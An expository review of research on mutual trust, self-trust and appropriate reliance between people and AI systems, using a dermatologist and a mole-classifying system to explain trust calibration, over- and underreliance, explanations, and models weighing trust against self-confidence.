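# Mutual Trust, Self-Trust and Appropriate Reliance in Teams of People and AI Systems

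## The four trust judgements between a person and an AI system

A person and an AI system working on the same problem will sometimes reach different answers, and they can act on only one. Researchers who study trust in human-AI teams examine how each party estimates the other's reliability and its own, how these estimates go wrong, and when it is better for one party to follow the other. This research began with autopilots and industrial controllers and now extends to other fields, including healthcare and logistics.

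A dermatologist might examine a dark, uneven mole on a patient's back and think it is malignant, while the clinic's AI system, which classifies photographs of skin lesions, labels it benign. If she is right, the mole has to come out soon. Otherwise, the patient can go home. She could remove the mole and let a pathologist settle the matter, which would leave the patient with a scar and an anxious week, whereas leaving a melanoma in place could be fatal.

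Suppose a doctor believes that an AI system classifies a certain kind of mole correctly nine times in ten, and that she does so nineteen times in twenty. By these estimates, she has reason to trust her own judgement over the system's, even though she thinks the system is usually right. To decide whether to defer, she needs to estimate both the system's accuracy and her own, and either estimate may be wrong. She may have heard inflated claims about the system, or she may remember her successes better than her mistakes.

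The system's own estimates matter when it does more than output a label. Some systems can ask for a sharper photograph, warn the doctor that she may be making a mistake, or pass the case to a second doctor, and the choice depends partly on how likely the label is to be correct. A 0.55 probability that the mole is benign calls for different behaviour from a 0.99 probability, provided these probabilities match how often the system is right. The choice also depends on which doctor the system disagrees with. If the clinic's records show that this dermatologist misses almost no melanomas but calls many harmless moles malignant, her judgement that a mole is malignant is fairly weak evidence. The same judgement should count for much more from a colleague who seldom calls moles malignant.

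So the disagreement over one mole involves four judgements:

| | About the dermatologist | About the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The dermatologist's judgement | Self-trust: how often she is right about moles like this one | Trust: how often the system is right about them, and whether it serves the patient's interest |
| The AI system's judgement | Artificial trust: an internal estimate of how reliable she is on such moles | Self-trust: an estimate of how likely its own "benign" is to be correct |

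Self-trust here means a party's estimate of its own reliability on the task, which is narrower than the usual philosophical meaning. Artificial trust is an AI system's internal estimate of another party's trustworthiness, which the system uses to decide whether to rely on that party. Whether this is trust in any fuller sense is disputed.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on trust in machines starts from the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Both conditions matter. If the dermatologist already had the pathologist's report, she would not need to trust anyone about the mole, and if nothing depended on the answer, she would lose nothing by being wrong. The word "agent" covers both people and machines,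 which helps explain why the definition is so widely used.

An older definition, from management research, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). Lee and See reconcile the two definitions using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On their account, trust is an attitude, and a willingness to be vulnerable is an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour.

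Defining trust as a belief is the simplest way to compare trust in both directions, because an AI system can hold an estimate whether or not one thinks machines can have attitudes. Trust is a party's belief, held under uncertainty and risk, that another will do a given task well and in good faith. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on another's judgement or leaving a task to them, whatever one believes about them. Trustworthiness is how well a party actually merits trust on a given task.

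Trustworthiness depends partly on who is doing the trusting. A system's accuracy on a set of moles is the same whoever consults it, but Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that good faith toward someone depends on who that person is and what values the two parties share. For example, a colleague may deserve one doctor's trust but not another's.

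### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed some two dozen earlier accounts of what makes people trust each other and reduced them to three grounds for trust. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is how far the trustor (the party that trusts) believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit to the trustee. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* similarly bases a speaker's standing with listeners on intelligence, character and goodwill.

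The three can vary independently, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust. In their example, a mentor who means well but does not know how the company works can damage a protégé's career. A mentor who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to the protégé may use the protégé's admission of mistakes to benefit the company at the protégé's expense.

The account so far concerns trust between people, and Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. A program that sorts photographs does not fit that description well. Lee and See adapted the three-part structure to automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers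 built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended.

Ability applies fully to an AI system as trustee. The dermatologist can ask how many melanomas the system has caught. Integrity applies partly. She can ask whether the system treats similar moles alike and whether its method is one she could defend, but a consistent algorithm has not resisted temptation, which is much of what people admire in an honest colleague. Judgements of benevolence mostly shift to the people behind the system. If the manufacturer had set the threshold for "malignant" high because its customers, the insurers, wanted fewer operations, the dermatologist would have good reason to distrust the system's "benign", but she would blame the manufacturer. Tielman and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers can separate trust in an AI system from trust in the company that makes it or the manager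 who brings it in. The volition clause requires only that the trustor *perceive* volition, so a user who believes a conversational system has intentions of its own may well judge its benevolence as she would a colleague's, whether or not she is right.

When the AI system is the trustor, ability is again the easiest to judge. The clinic can compare the dermatologist's past opinions with pathology results, and the system can estimate how often she is right about each kind of mole. Her conduct can serve as a proxy for integrity, such as whether she examines the mole before looking at the system's answer and whether she records what she saw. Benevolence toward the trustor makes little sense here, since it is hard to say what it would mean for a doctor to wish a classifier well. Benevolence toward the patient does make sense, and it concerns whether she is trying to get the diagnosis right or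 to clear the queue. Tielman and colleagues warn that both integrity and benevolence are difficult to reduce to single actions that a machine could observe.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

At the end of a long shift, a dermatologist has forty photographs left to review. She has distrusted the AI system since it missed a melanoma in the spring, but she accepts its "benign" on case after case because a proper second look takes five minutes she does not have. A month later she has come to think highly of the system, but its results are in a separate program with a slow login, so she judges the photographs by eye.

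Lee and See describe the second situation in general terms. Operators who trust automation and intend to use it may lack the time to engage it, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise treats trust as one of several causes of reliance, along with self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. Authority can also cause reliance. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who does not trust a colleague but cooperates anyway, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee appears to trust the colleague, but he is only protected by the manager. Similarly, if a hospital requires a written justification whenever a doctor overrules the system, some doctors will agree with the system just to avoid the paperwork.

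How often doctors accept a system's advice therefore does not show how far they trust it. Researchers have not always separated the two. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found many overlapping terms, including "calibrated trust", "warranted trust" and "appropriate reliance". One definition it collected equates appropriate trust with the share of tasks on which participants either used a correct model prediction or did not use a wrong one. This measures behaviour, so the tired dermatologist would score well whenever the system was right, even though she still distrusted it.

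Overreliance is following advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed. A dermatologist over-relies if she accepts a system's answer of "benign" for a melanoma against the evidence in front of her. She under-relies if she cuts out a harmless mole when she had every reason to accept the system's answer. Both definitions depend on what she should have done, because a bad result alone does not prove a bad decision. If a doctor follows a system that is right 99 times in 100, and nothing warns her that it is wrong this time, she has been unlucky but has not over-relied.

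Writers on automation often use "misuse" and "disuse" to mean roughly over-reliance and under-reliance. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused an automated navigation system when they failed to step in after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills fell into disuse when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. An AI system can make both mistakes. It over-relies on the dermatologist if it withdraws a correct warning merely because she disagrees, and under-relies on her if it keeps overriding a reading that is better than its own.

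### Trust in what, and how much

We can't usefully say how far a person trusts a system without naming a task. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a technically gifted employee whom a firm trusts to do analysis but would not send to meet an important customer. Lee and See draw finer distinctions. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes, and high temporal specificity when it reflects moment-to-moment changes in capability. It has good resolution when large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust.

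Trust that matches a system's average accuracy can still be wrong for particular kinds of case. Suppose a hypothetical system correctly classifies 95 percent of moles on the trunk and 60 percent of those under fingernails, and that 90 percent of a clinic's cases are on the trunk and the rest under fingernails. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5 percent. A dermatologist who gives every answer 91.5 percent trust will trust the system slightly too little on the trunk and far too much on nails, where accurate trust matters most. Her trust can also become wrong over time if it stays the same while a new camera or a different mix of patients changes the conditions from those the system was trained for.

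Mehrotra and colleagues write the general condition as an equation. Let T(x, y) stand for x's trust in y, as a belief, and TW(y) for y's actual trustworthiness. A person's trust in an AI system is appropriate when

T(person, AI) = TW(AI).

Overtrust is T(person, AI) > TW(AI), and undertrust is T(person, AI) < TW(AI). Their equation covers one cell of the table, but the same form applies to all four. The AI system's trust in the person should equal TW(person), and each party's self-trust should equal its own trustworthiness. If trust is specific to tasks, each equation has to hold for each task and, as nearly as possible, for each case.

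More trust is not the aim, because raising a doctor's trust helps if it was too low but does harm if it was already high enough. Tielman and colleagues observe that much of the research has nonetheless focused on increasing trust, with far less on how to lower it when it is too high.

Correct trust does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies cite experiments in which calibrating people's trust failed to improve performance, and they offer Chiou and Lee's explanation that calibration does not matter when the person and the machine have highly correlated patterns of performance. If the dermatologist and the system misjudge the same moles, knowing exactly where the system is weak gains her little, because she is weak there too. She may also sometimes reasonably rely on a system that she correctly believes is worse than she is. If it can sort the routine photographs tolerably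 well while she attends to a patient who is bleeding, the time saved may be worth the extra errors. The equation shows whether her belief is accurate, but how she should act on an accurate belief depends on the stakes and on what else needs her attention.

### How trust came to run both ways

Researchers in three fields worked on different parts of the table, mostly without talking to each other. Organisational psychologists studied trust among people. Mayer and colleagues wrote when American companies were setting up self-directed teams, where trust had to replace supervision. Computer scientists who built multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact with no person involved, gave those programs simple models of trust, so that one could estimate from experience or reputation whether another was likely to deliver. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines,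 asked when operators trust automation. In 1987 Muir proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids, and in 1994 Lee and Moray examined operators' trust together with their self-confidence, which belongs to a second cell of the table.

Researchers in these fields had little reason to ask how far a machine should trust a person. The question became practical when designers began to treat AI systems as teammates, because a system that assigns work has to account for what its human partners are able and willing to do. In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues introduced the term "artificial trust" for a machine's trust in a person. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists then discussed the subject at three workshops in 2023 and 2024, which led to the overview by Tielman and colleagues.

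The idea has met resistance because people dislike the thought that a machine may classify them as untrustworthy, and because a system able to distrust people might overrule them when it should not. Tielman and colleagues respond with the example of an agent that needs help and can ask either of two people, one busy and far away, the other idle and close by. Trusting the busy person less for this task is not an insult, and it saves time. But they partly concede the second objection, suggesting that in morally sensitive situations designers might prefer a system that trusts people somewhat too much over one that trusts them too little. Such a design would deliberately depart from the equation, but only for the system's trust in people.

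## How a person comes to trust an AI system

Trust in an AI system often forms in this order: a prior disposition, a first impression, experience of outcomes, and revision. A dermatologist whose clinic installs a system to classify moles has some opinion of it before she uses it. She may like new software in general, or a colleague may have complained about this product. In the first week she sees how the system presents its answers and whether they look sensible. Pathology reports then come back on the moles she removes, and she can revise her opinion. If the later steps worked well, mistakes in the earlier ones would matter little, because the evidence would correct them.

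### Disposition, situation and experience

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) summarises Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk, and on the person's temporary states, such as mood and confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from experience of how the technology performs. In this model, a system's appearance and style of communication affect trust only if the person takes them as signs of how well it performs.

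The dermatologist may therefore trust the same system more on a hectic afternoon than on a quiet morning, even though she has learned nothing new about it. Her disposition matters most at the start, when she has little direct knowledge of the system. First impressions can also last. McGrath and colleagues cite a study in which human co-workers' early performance affected people's trust in them more than their later performance did. If the same holds for software, a dermatologist who sees two errors in the first week may keep distrusting a system that is usually right.

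People seem more likely to begin with too much trust in an AI program than too little. McGrath and colleagues report that trust in robots tends to start low and rise, while trust in AI systems without a body tends to start high and fall. In the lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants with a low- or medium-accuracy AI adviser significantly overestimated its accuracy, while those with a high-accuracy adviser had about the right expectation. When participants learned the true accuracy of the weaker advisers, they relied on them less.

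### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See's performance, process and purpose also give a person three kinds of information, which support different conclusions. The system's past performance shows the dermatologist how often it has been right about moles like those it has already assessed, but is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. Knowing the process can help with those. If she knows that the developers trained the system mostly on photographs of the trunk, she has reason to doubt its answer about a fingernail even before it makes a mistake there. Knowing the system's purpose helps her interpret its answers. If the developers built it to help general practitioners decide whom to refer, they may have accepted many false alarms, and "malignant" would then mean something closer to "send this patient to a specialist".

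In Lee and See's model, trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, and relying on it lets them see how it performs, which in turn affects their trust. A dermatologist who distrusts an AI system so much that she never uses it will get no evidence against her distrust. If she instead accepts every "benign" result without checking, she will not find out about the melanomas it misses until those patients come back.

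### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in an AI system is trust that it will uphold a particular contract. A contract here is any behaviour the user counts on, whether or not anyone has written it down. The dermatologist might trust the system to diagnose accurately but not to keep her patients' photographs private.

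Jacovi and colleagues argue that when the contract is for a model to be correct, the user is really trusting that they can see what separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. They use a case similar to the following. Two systems judge loan applications, and each is right half the time. The first guesses at random. The second is correct for 90 percent of employees and 10 percent of self-employed people, and the two groups are equally large. Neither system is useful to a loan officer who doesn't know this pattern, but an officer who knows it can follow the second system on employees and do the opposite of what it recommends for self-employed people.

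On their account, trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's actual trustworthiness. This is a stricter condition than trust matching trustworthiness. Suppose the dermatologist puts the system's accuracy at 90 percent because she likes the interface, and 90 percent happens to be right. Her trust matches the system's trustworthiness by luck, but it is unwarranted because she would trust a much worse model just as much if it had the same interface.

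Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust. Extrinsic trust comes from observing how the system behaves, which a doctor mostly does by comparing its answers with outcomes. Intrinsic trust comes from observing how the system reasons, usually by reading its explanations.

### Trust in continuing teamwork

McGrath and colleagues designed the CHAI-T framework for teams in which a person and an AI system work together over a long period. The framework divides their work into performance episodes, each ending with feedback. For example, an AI system that monitors a data stream might find an anomaly it cannot identify and alert a person, who deals with the problem and tells the system what it was. The inputs to an episode are the characteristics of the person, the technology and the setting. Trust develops as the team plans, coordinates and watches for errors, and the resulting level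 of trust becomes an input to the next episode.

Earlier models mostly list what affects trust, whereas CHAI-T also shows where a team could change it. A clinic can do little about a dermatologist's personality, but it can have her check a sample of the system's answers every week. In CHAI-T, the same information can also matter more at one stage than another. Explanations might be essential when she first uses the system and add little once she has seen how it performs over a long period.

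CHAI-T is a guide to building models of particular teams and makes few predictions of its own. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that lists more than 470 factors affecting trust in AI, and leave researchers to find out which matter for a given team. They also say experiments must establish whether processes familiar from human teams work when one teammate is a machine. The framework can improve calibration only if people learn from the feedback that ends each episode.

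### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this kind of learning in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. The researchers told the physicians that an AI system had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

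The classification was false. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

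| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Mean effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the AI's error. They gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. About 89 percent of that group got the drug, and patients had a 70 percent chance of recovering with it and a 20 percent chance without it. On average, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" group would therefore recover, compared with 48 percent of the other group. A physician who only noticed which group did better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake,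 she had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

Even that comparison would not have shown one physician whether the recovery rates really differed. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two rates would differ by at least 14 percentage points about a third of the time by chance alone. A physician who started with good reason to believe the labels could reasonably have still believed in a modest difference at the end of the task.

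The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment, where treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate overall. Each physician could compare roughly 35 patients in one group with 25 in the other. Chance could produce a gap in recovery rates, but very rarely one as large as the ratings imply. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective, perhaps because they saw more patients recover after taking it and fewer recover without it.

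In the first experiment only, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The mean rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", although the labels carried no information. They found no sign that the labels had more influence on the treatment choices of physicians who rated the AI as more reliable. These ratings would therefore have been of little use for identifying which physicians relied on the system.

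Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly sensible. Nobody had told the physicians whether the system was experimental or validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The disease was invented, so they had no medical knowledge to challenge the labels with. The experiments also do not show that physicians are especially inclined to believe an AI system, because no group received the same labels from a human. In an earlier study by the same team, lay people made the same mistakes when the researchers did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI.

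### Which signals help

If people learn slowly from outcomes, designers can instead give them information about the system's reliability. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with 272 lay participants, who predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI system was right in 32 of the 40 cases, so a participant who always followed it would score 80 percent.

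In a study by Behzad and colleagues, participants who had no AI system scored 78.0 percent on average. Those who saw only the system's predictions scored 79.0 percent, and those who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant. Participants who saw the system's confidence in each prediction scored 82.5 percent, and those who saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people scored 81.5 percent. Both of these groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the researchers had recruited that group separately and had not assigned people to it at random.

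In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Wang, Gurney, Behzad and two others draw lessons for physicians from what appears to be the same study. They emphasise that telling people a system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did. A figure of 80 percent is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone identify the eight wrong answers. An accuracy figure can still correct a mistaken general impression, as it did for participants who had overestimated a weak lie detector. But people may not act on what they learn. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

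Wang's abstract also presents the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. Behzad and colleagues' results do not support this well. They chose the system's eight errors so that both signals were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Participants who saw either signal followed the system less often than those who saw only the predictions when the signal was low, but more often when it was misleadingly high. The similar-case group followed the overconfident errors slightly less than the confidence group, but the difference was not statistically significant. No doctors took part in the study, and they have more knowledge to help them catch such errors.

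Designers can also describe a system's weaknesses in words. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), one AI system had trouble telling two kinds of woodpecker apart. People who saw only its predictions did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but people who also knew about the weakness did not. However, the descriptions did not raise overall accuracy on a task with satellite images.

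In all these studies, the researchers chose what participants saw. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead observed what people pay attention to when they compete alongside AI teammates. They ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced human players and 16 AI agents, built on now-superseded models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer by itself, and the team lost points if it interrupted with a wrong answer. The humans could mute the AI to prevent this. On other questions, the humans gave an initial answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer.

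Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted an AI teammate. One team asked to mute an agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90 percent confidence, to a question whose correct answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but only 9 percent of the muting decisions came at the best moment. Most came late, after the AI had had the chance to lose points. A smaller number came too early, by nearly ten questions on average in a game of twenty.

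When teams revised their own answers, they relied most often on agreement between AI teammates (54.8 percent of decisions), followed by their own knowledge (35.0 percent), explanations (4.4 percent) and confidence scores (2.2 percent). Teams that followed confidence scores were right only 52.3 percent of the time, though there were few such decisions. Teams that followed agreement were right much more often, but when the AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10 percent of the time.

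These figures do not show that any cue caused a decision. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted which cues the players mentioned, so the figures leave out any influence that players did not mention. Gor and colleagues also warn that an AI system may be more confident and give better explanations on easier questions. Players would then seem to respond to the confidence or the explanation when they were responding to how easy the question was. Researchers would have to vary the cues at random to separate these possibilities.

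### What explanations do to trust

A track record helps only when it includes enough similar cases, and for a rare mole there may be none. This is the best argument for explanations. If the system marks the area that led it to answer "malignant", and that area is a ruler lying beside the mole, the dermatologist can reject the answer without waiting for the pathology result. Explanations would then produce warranted trust, because her trust would rise and fall with the quality of the system's reasoning.

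Explanations can help people judge when to trust an AI system only if good explanations accompany correct answers and people notice which ones are good. Gor and colleagues found that how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted whether the AI's answer was correct in 76 percent of cases, but people's choices followed surface features such as quotations. The exception was that people were more likely to accept explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question, and those explanations were also more likely to accompany correct answers.

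Explanations can also make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and found that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The type of explanation may matter. In a pilot study reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice 62.0 percent of the time without an explanation, 62.5 percent with one that showed which features had influenced the AI, and 70.9 percent when the explanation was a predicted outcome, though individuals varied widely.

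An explanation can be useful on average and still fail to protect against errors, as a chest X-ray experiment shows. Yi, Huang and colleagues gave physicians AI advice with either a local explanation, based on features of the image, or a global one, based on prototypes. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, when the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6 and 26.1 percent of the time, respectively.

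Compared with global explanations, local ones therefore raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, local explanations would give better average accuracy for any AI system that was right more than a quarter of the time. But neither kind enabled most physicians to reject wrong advice. The figures also do not include a group that received no explanations, so they do not show how much of the harm came from the advice itself.

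Timing may affect how persuasive an explanation is. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis beforehand might reduce this effect, but they might then side with an AI that repeats their mistake. In the study by Gor and colleagues, trivia teams always answered first. When one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 percent of the time.

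## How a person judges their own competence

A dermatologist who commits to a diagnosis before she sees the AI system's answer still has to decide how much to trust her own diagnosis. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of intellectual self-trust, a term that also covers people's general reliance on their memory, senses and reasoning.

### Self-trust and trust in others

Nobody can test their own faculties without using them. If the dermatologist doubts her memory of a patient, she can look at her notes, but she must then trust her eyes, and her memory that the notes are hers. In *Self-Trust*, Keith Lehrer (1997) accepts this circularity. On his view, a person who accepts that she is worthy of her own trust has a reason to accept the things she accepts, including that claim itself. He compares the claim to the keystone of an arch, which holds up the other stones and also rests on them.

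Richard Foley (2001), in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, agrees that we have no independent guarantee of our own reliability, and uses this to argue that we should trust other people. We trust our own faculties without a guarantee. Other people have similar faculties and live in a similar world, and we got many of our beliefs from them. If we trusted ourselves and gave them no credit at all, we would be treating similar cases differently. So a stranger's belief gives us some reason to share it, even if we know nothing about her record.

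Foley thinks this reason is easily defeated. If I already hold the opposite opinion, my trust in myself normally cancels the trust I would have given the stranger, unless I have grounds for thinking she is in a better position to know. The argument from consistency therefore helps the dermatologist least when she and a colleague disagree about a mole. She then needs evidence about which of them judges moles better.

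Foley's argument applies only partly to machines. A program that classifies photographs does not have faculties like the dermatologist's. It may have learned from labels that doctors supplied, so its output reflects some of their judgement, but it can reach the same labels by a method that fails on a new camera or a new group of patients. She could consistently trust a human stranger a little by default and an unfamiliar program not at all until she has seen its record. But she also trusts her ability to read a table of results. If the table shows that the program was right about 95 percent of moles like this one, she can't consistently trust her reading of the table and ignore what it implies about the program.

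Linda Zagzebski goes further than Foley in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose I judge, as conscientiously as I can, that I will reach the truth more often by believing what someone else believes than by reasoning for myself. Zagzebski argues that that person's belief should then replace my own reasons, not just be added to them. She adapts this idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The argument for it is that a person who keeps weighing her own reasons will sometimes overrule the better judge, and will usually do worse than if she had deferred. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when an authority says something absurd. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh with everything else we know.

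The disagreement depends on whether people are more accurate than the system when they feel sure of their own answers, as some invented figures show. Suppose an AI system is right about 90 percent of moles and a dermatologist is right about 80 percent. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90 percent of the time. But suppose she feels sure about a quarter of the moles and is right about 97 percent of those, while the system's accuracy is the same on every group. If she keeps her own answer when she feels sure and follows the system otherwise, she will be right 0.25 × 97 + 0.75 × 90, or about 92 percent of the time. If she is right only 80 percent of the time when she feels sure, the same policy gives 87.5 percent, and she would do better to take Zagzebski's advice and always follow the system.

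A person's confidence in her own competence can have causes other than her past performance. Karen Jones (2012), in *The Politics of Intellectual Self-Trust*, describes self-trust as a kind of optimism about one's competence in a domain. This optimism shows in how confident a person feels, how readily she acts on her conclusions, and how often she rechecks them. Jones argues that self-trust also depends on how other people treat her. If colleagues habitually doubt a junior doctor, she may come to doubt her sound judgements, while a senior doctor whom nobody challenges may go on trusting poor ones.

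### Trust minus self-confidence

In an experiment published in 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray measured how self-confidence affects reliance on automation. People operated a simulated pasteurisation plant and could run its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults that disrupted either manual or automatic control. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

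Operators generally used automatic control when their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. Lee and See report that a statistical model of the experiment explained 60 to 86 percent of the variance in reliance. The model included each operator's bias and recent use of the automation as well as trust and self-confidence, so the difference between the two ratings did not explain all of that variance. The ratings varied independently, which suggests that operators were not just reporting one general feeling about the plant.

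Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the finding into a model that runs step by step. A person's preference for automation at step *n* is

P(*n*) = T(*n*) − SC(*n*),

where T is trust in the automation and SC is self-confidence. Both change gradually. Leaving out random variation, self-confidence follows the rule

SC(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × SC(*n* − 1) + *s* × B(*n*),

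where B is what the person currently believes about her own capability and *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly her confidence catches up with that belief. Trust follows the same rule, using her belief about the automation. She also needs a minimum difference, θ, before she changes what she is doing. She switches to automation when P rises above θ, and back to manual control when it falls below −θ.

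Suppose a dermatologist's trust in an AI system stays at 0.80, *s* is 0.5 and θ is 0.10. Her self-confidence starts at 0.90, and she relies on her own judgement. Then the laboratory reports that several moles she called benign were melanomas, so she puts her accuracy at 0.60. Two weeks later the laboratory admits that it mixed up the samples and that she was right about all of them, so she puts her accuracy at 0.95.

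| Week | Belief about own accuracy | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Whose judgement she follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | Her own |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.05 | Her own |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | +0.13 | The system's |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.01 | The system's |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.08 | The system's |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.12 | Her own |

The dermatologist's reliance on the system changes twice, although the system's performance and her trust in it stay the same throughout, and she is as skilled in week 2 as in week 0. Her reliance is also slow to change. In week 4 she believes she is much better than the system but still follows it, because her confidence has not fully recovered and the difference between her self-confidence and her trust in the system has not reached the threshold.

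Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in reliance across four conditions. Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by searching for values that fitted these data, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the model would predict a new experiment. The threshold does seem to reflect how people behave, because participants mostly spent a whole trial in either automatic or manual control. Without the threshold, the model predicted that they would switch back and forth, and it accounted for only 6 percent of the variance in the condition where Gao and Lee tested this.

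In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated a 1996 simulated-plant experiment by Muir and Moray in which trust had seemed to begin with faith in the machine. They found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. That result concerns how trust develops, not the role of self-confidence, which has wider support. For example, Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

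A plant operator hands control to an automated system, while a doctor usually receives advice and makes the decision herself. Papantonis and Belle (2023) point out in *Why not both?* that researchers had paid much less attention to the self-confidence of people who receive advice. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, using cases chosen so that the people and the model were each sometimes confident and sometimes not. Participants' self-confidence significantly affected how accurate they were with the model's help.

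### How accurate self-confidence is

The subtraction model describes what people do, which works well only if both numbers are about right. There is some evidence that people overrate themselves. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system was built from their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

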